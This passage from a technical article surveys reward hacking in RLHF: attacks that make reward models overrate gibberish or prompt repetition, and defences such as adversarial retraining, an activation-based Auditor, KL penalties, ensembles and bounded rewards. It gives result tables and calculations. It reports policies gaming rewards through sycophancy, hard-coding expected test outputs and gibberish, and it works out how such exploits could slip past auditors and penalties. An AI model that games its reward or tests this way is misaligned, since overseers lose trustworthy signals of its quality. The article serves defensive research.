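| Answer that both models score low | −1.0 | −2.0 | −26.0 |
| Gibberish that both models overrate | 3.0 | 2.5 | −22.0 |

Training pushes the attacker towards the second row and away from the fourth, although the fourth is the more serious failure. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM may miss a bad response if every reward model overrates it.

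They keep only responses that pass the threshold and on which the two models disagree unusually strongly. They pair each one, as the rejected response, with an ordinary response that scored above average, so the pairs need no labeling. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the human preference data, train a new reward model from scratch, and attack that one too. The attack stopped working after two rounds.

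### What the attacks and the retraining achieved

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models. An attack succeeded if the target preferred the attacker's response and a judge preferred the alternative.

| Target | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Llama 405B as judge | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% | Repeating the prompt |
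| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% | Gibberish in the middle of a long response |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% | No punctuation |

With human judges, neither of the two older attacks in the comparison had a success rate above 24% on any target. Each human figure is based on about 50 samples. The same responses may fool both the model judges and the target, which could explain why Llama 405B recognised so few successes on the 70-billion-parameter model.

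Bukharin and colleagues trained new 8-billion-parameter reward models on public preference data, rather than repairing the three large ones, and used them to train Llama policies. With Adv-RM, a policy kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with conventional training. In a second set-up, where a larger reward model stood in for human preferences, Adv-RM improved the best policy only slightly, and the main gain was that the policy didn't deteriorate later. So Adv-RM mostly delays or prevents reward hacking and does little to raise peak quality.

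It also triples the computation, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours. Using more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the trained policies worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety in the attacks.

### Whether a patch covers new attacks

Later work searches for failures differently. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) use the reward model's scores to steer a language model towards responses that the reward model misjudges, then retrain on about 5% of the examples. They explicitly don't claim universal robustness. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* pits a model that checks reasoning steps against an opponent during training, because a checker trained on a fixed set of mistakes tends to miss new ones.

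Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) test that problem most directly in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. They took 300 rejected responses that a 3-billion-parameter reward model scored below the preferred ones, and edited each for up to 512 steps to try to make it outscore its preferred counterpart. One attack, HotFlip, uses the reward model's gradients to choose token swaps. Another takes plausible substitutes from a separate language model.

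| Reward model's training | Misspellings and word shuffles | HotFlip | Plausible substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% |
| Against HotFlip | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% |
| Against four kinds of attack | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% |

Training against HotFlip also helped against simple misspellings, but plausible substitutes still succeeded almost every time, although the average number of edits rose from 49 to 83 with the combined training. Tamber and colleagues warn that a smaller search budget would make every model look more robust than it is. They also trained 8-billion-parameter policies with the hardened reward models, and a judge preferred their outputs to those of policies trained with an ordinary reward model by 46% to 43% in one comparison and 46% to 39% in another.

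Adv-RM's search is less likely to find gibberish like TOMPA's than a synonym, because its attacker writes fluent text and has no token mapping to scramble it. Zhang and colleagues class Adv-RM's attacks as readable, although it also found gibberish on Llama-Nemotron, so the boundary between readable and unreadable attacks isn't strict. That gibberish was part of a long, otherwise normal response, and nothing in Adv-RM's results suggests that its attacker would produce 2,000 tokens with no normal text.

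A team could skip that search and add TOMPA's own outputs as rejected responses, which Zhang and colleagues suggest only as future work. Labelling would be trivial, since any sensible answer is better. Learning the known examples should be easy too. The usual loss for a preference pair is $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. The strength with which it pulls the two scores apart is

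$$1 - \sigma(r_w - r_l).$$

For a pair in which a GPT-5 answer scored +17.48 and permuted gibberish scored +43.78, this gradient weight is almost exactly 1. For an ordinary pair that the model already orders correctly by three points, it is 0.05. If the team continued training the existing reward model, the gibberish pair would initially have about 20 times the weight of the ordinary pair.

Training on 1,000 of TOMPA's winning responses could teach the reward model to penalise little beyond the few fragments they repeat. With another permutation, the search might then find a different pattern. The informative test is to run TOMPA again on the patched model, with new permutations and the full 768,000 scores, and compare how quickly its rewards pass those of the GPT-5 answers.

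Another kind of training data might generalise better. RRM, which Bukharin and colleagues used as a comparison, trains the reward model to prefer a response written for the given prompt over one written for a different prompt. This targets a weakness that TOMPA exploits, since the scores of its gibberish hardly depend on the prompt. But RRM's mismatched responses are still fluent, so the reward model may not learn to reject strings that answer no prompt. In Bukharin and colleagues' policy training, RRM performed well but was less stable than Adv-RM.

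### Auditing the reward during training

A retrained reward model is fixed again once policy training begins. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, leave the reward model as it is and train a separate classifier, the Auditor, on its internal activations. A policy called the Hacker searches for exploits that the Auditor misses, and the Auditor learns from them. During ordinary RLHF, the Auditor's estimate $A$ that a response is genuine then scales the reward:

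$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \cdot A^{\gamma}.$$

The exponent $\gamma$, set to 2 or 3, controls how sharply suspicion reduces the reward. Among responses with similarly high rewards, the Auditor's scores averaged 0.89 for genuine responses and 0.21 for exploits.

Beigi and colleagues also ran Adv-RM and several other defences on the same tasks, which is the closest thing to a replication of Adv-RM so far. These are their results for Llama 3.1 8B. Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees. Code gaming means passing tests with tricks such as hard-coding the expected output.

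| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% |
| Reward model ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's outputs | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% |

Adv-RM reduced code gaming, but more than half of the increase caused by PPO remained. Beigi and colleagues explain that its two reward models share biases from their training data and so give such exploits similar scores. In a comparison run by its own developers, the Auditor did best of the defences on all three measures. Plain PPO was the only method that produced a more helpful policy, and the difference was slight.

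For a GPT-5 answer to outscore TOMPA's gibberish, the Auditor would have to detect the gibberish at least moderately well. With $\gamma$ = 2 and an Auditor estimate of 0.89, the GPT-5 answer's reward would fall from 17.48 to 13.8. The gibberish, which starts at +43.78, would score lower than that only if the Auditor's estimate for it was under 0.56. The Auditor hasn't trained on anything like it, because a KL penalty keeps the Hacker close to normal language to prevent degenerate outputs. Detection transferred well between sycophancy and excessive length but poorly between either of those and code gaming, so it may not transfer to gibberish.

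The Auditor also stays frozen during policy training, so a TOMPA-style policy could be optimized against the gated score like any other reward until it produces strings that fool both models. The formula also needs positive rewards. If the interface is faulty and gibberish scores −17, an estimate of 0.21 turns that into −0.75, so flagging the response raises its reward. A team would first have to shift its reward model's scores above zero.

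### What a KL penalty can stop

A KL penalty discourages large changes to the policy but leaves the reward model unchanged. In a PPO experiment in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) raised the penalty's weight from 0.01 to 0.1. The reward fell, but a judge preferred the policy's responses more often. The penalty also makes improvement slower or smaller. In Beigi and colleagues' comparison, it lowered helpfulness by 9.1 points.

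How much protection this gives against gibberish depends on whether the policy has to write the gibberish itself. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, searched directly for token strings that Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, would score highly. Their best string gained only 1.9 points over a typical response, and the reference model's log-probability for it was about −1,340. For a policy that always writes one string $s$, the penalised objective improves only if

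$$\Delta R > -\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(s \mid x),$$

where $\Delta R$ is the gain in reward and $\beta$ is the penalty's weight. For the Starling string, $\beta$ would have to be below about 0.0014. Any usual weight would have made it a bad bargain.

TOMPA's rewards are far larger. In the permutation experiment on the Llama reward model, the average reward rose by 61.93 points. With raw rewards and $\beta$ = 0.1, that gain would offset the KL penalty on a response with a log-probability of −619 under the reference model, or −0.30 per token over 2,048 tokens. This corresponds to a typical token probability of about 74%. At $\beta$ = 0.01, about 5% would be enough. A response as repetitive as TOMPA's could reach these probabilities. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so these thresholds don't apply to it directly.

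A faulty interface weakens the penalty further, because the trainer computes it on the policy's own tokens. In the toy vocabularies, a policy that writes "Paris." incurs no extra penalty when the reward model receives "catParis.". The policy and the reference model are identical at the start of training, so the penalty is zero and does not restrain the first update. A wrong mapping already produces gibberish then, and the update follows the scores for that gibberish. Later, the penalty would keep the policy closer to normal language, and a team with an accidental mismatch might end up with a policy that has learned nothing useful but still writes well. This is an inference, as Zhang and colleagues set the penalty's weight to zero, so nobody has measured its effect on TOMPA.

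Kwa and colleagues also prove that a KL penalty can fail even when everything else works, if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme errors falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose a policy gives a response with score $t$ a probability of $10/t$, which adds about 10 to its average reward. If the reference model produces scores that high with probability $q$, the divergence is roughly

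$$\frac{10}{t} \log \frac{10/t}{q}.$$

| Extreme score $t$ | Share of responses | Divergence if $q = 1/t^2$ (heavy tail) | Divergence if $q = e^{-t}$ (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.092 | 9.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00016 | 10.0 |

If the reward distribution has a heavy tail, the policy can gain the same extra reward with almost no KL penalty by making the exploit rarer and more extreme. Doing so does not reduce the penalty if the tail is light. Most of the reward distributions that Kwa and colleagues sampled looked light-tailed, though the result for Starling on random tokens was ambiguous. However, their reward models were working properly, and a wrong token mapping would change the distribution. The nine permuted responses that beat GPT-5 before any training suggest a wide upper tail, but they are too few to establish its shape.

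### Reward model ensembles

A team can also train the policy on several reward models at once. The simplest rule averages their scores. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes more cautious rules that use the lowest score or subtract a penalty for disagreement among the models. These rules reduced reward hacking in simulated tests.

The rule for combining scores matters when only one reward model scores gibberish highly. Suppose that, on a common scale, a gibberish string scores +5 on one model and −3 on another, while a good answer scores +1 on both. Averaging gives both responses +1, but taking the lowest score gives the gibberish −3 and the good answer +1.

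Single reward models have distinct weak spots. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of a good response and a readable exploit. The models scored the good response higher in 68% to 84% of pairs on average, but each had at least one category where it was mediocre or worse. A 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones on most categories, so switching to a larger reward model isn't a reliable alternative.

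The main objection to ensembles is that their members can make the same errors. Wang and colleagues argue that retraining has a related problem, since policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often develop shared blind spots. TOMPA needs only a single number as its reward, so it could attack the lowest score of an ensemble exactly as it attacks one model's score. It is unknown whether strings exist that fool, for example, a Llama and a Qwen reward model at the same time.

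Penalising disagreement also adds noise to the rewards for ordinary responses, which make up most of a healthy run. Bukharin and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.05) between disagreement and quality for a normal policy's responses, compared with −0.70 for their attacker's. The penalty is therefore informative mainly for extreme responses.

An ensemble doesn't fix the interface between the policy and the reward model either. If the program garbles the response before sending it to every member, they all score the same wrong text. If members with different vocabularies instead receive the policy's raw token IDs, they would score different wrong texts and might disagree.

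### Bounded rewards

Some exploits pay off because nothing limits how high the reward can go. Fu and colleagues therefore compare each response with a reference response from the policy before reinforcement learning, and train on

$$R_{\text{bounded}} = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r - r_{\text{ref}})}}.$$

The bounded reward gives 0.5 to a response that matches the reference and can't exceed 1. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy was trained by PPO with each reward, and a judge compared it with the starting policy, with a correction for length. After one pass through the data, the policy won 0.1% of comparisons with the raw reward and 70.8% with the bounded reward. A bound alone isn't sufficient, since clipping the reward to within one standard deviation of its running average gave a win rate of 0%.

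But the bounded reward keeps responses in the same order. Gibberish that scored +43.78 still ranks above a GPT-5 answer that scored +17.48, though by a smaller margin. Beigi and colleagues found that genuine responses and exploits overlapped so heavily at high rewards that clipping couldn't separate them.

Under GRPO, which TOMPA uses, even the smaller margin may make no difference. If seven responses in a group have equal rewards and the eighth has a reward $d$ higher, the eighth gets the advantage

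$$\frac{7d/8}{\sqrt{7}\,d/8} = \sqrt{7} \approx 2.65,$$

whatever the size of $d$. One gibberish response among seven equally good answers would get the same reinforcement with or without the bound. Fu and colleagues did find a smaller benefit under GRPO, which they explain differently: much of the bound's value lies in stabilising the network that PPO trains to predict rewards, and GRPO doesn't have one.

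Kwa and colleagues agree that bounding the reward rules out the heavy-tail failure, but they point out a bad way to combine a bound with a KL penalty. If a team bounds the policy's average reward and then subtracts the KL divergence, the possible gain in reward is limited, and the best policy under this objective may be one that barely differs from the initial policy.

The bounded reward can hide a faulty interface. If the program scores the reference responses through the same wrong mapping, they score about −17, the starting level in the April version's identity attack on the Llama reward model. The policy's first responses then get a bounded reward of about 0.5, as in a normal run. By the time its gibberish reaches a raw score of −10, the bounded reward is 0.999. The curve would look like that of a finished, successful run, even though the raw scores were still below −3.42, the same reward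 model's score for random tokens.
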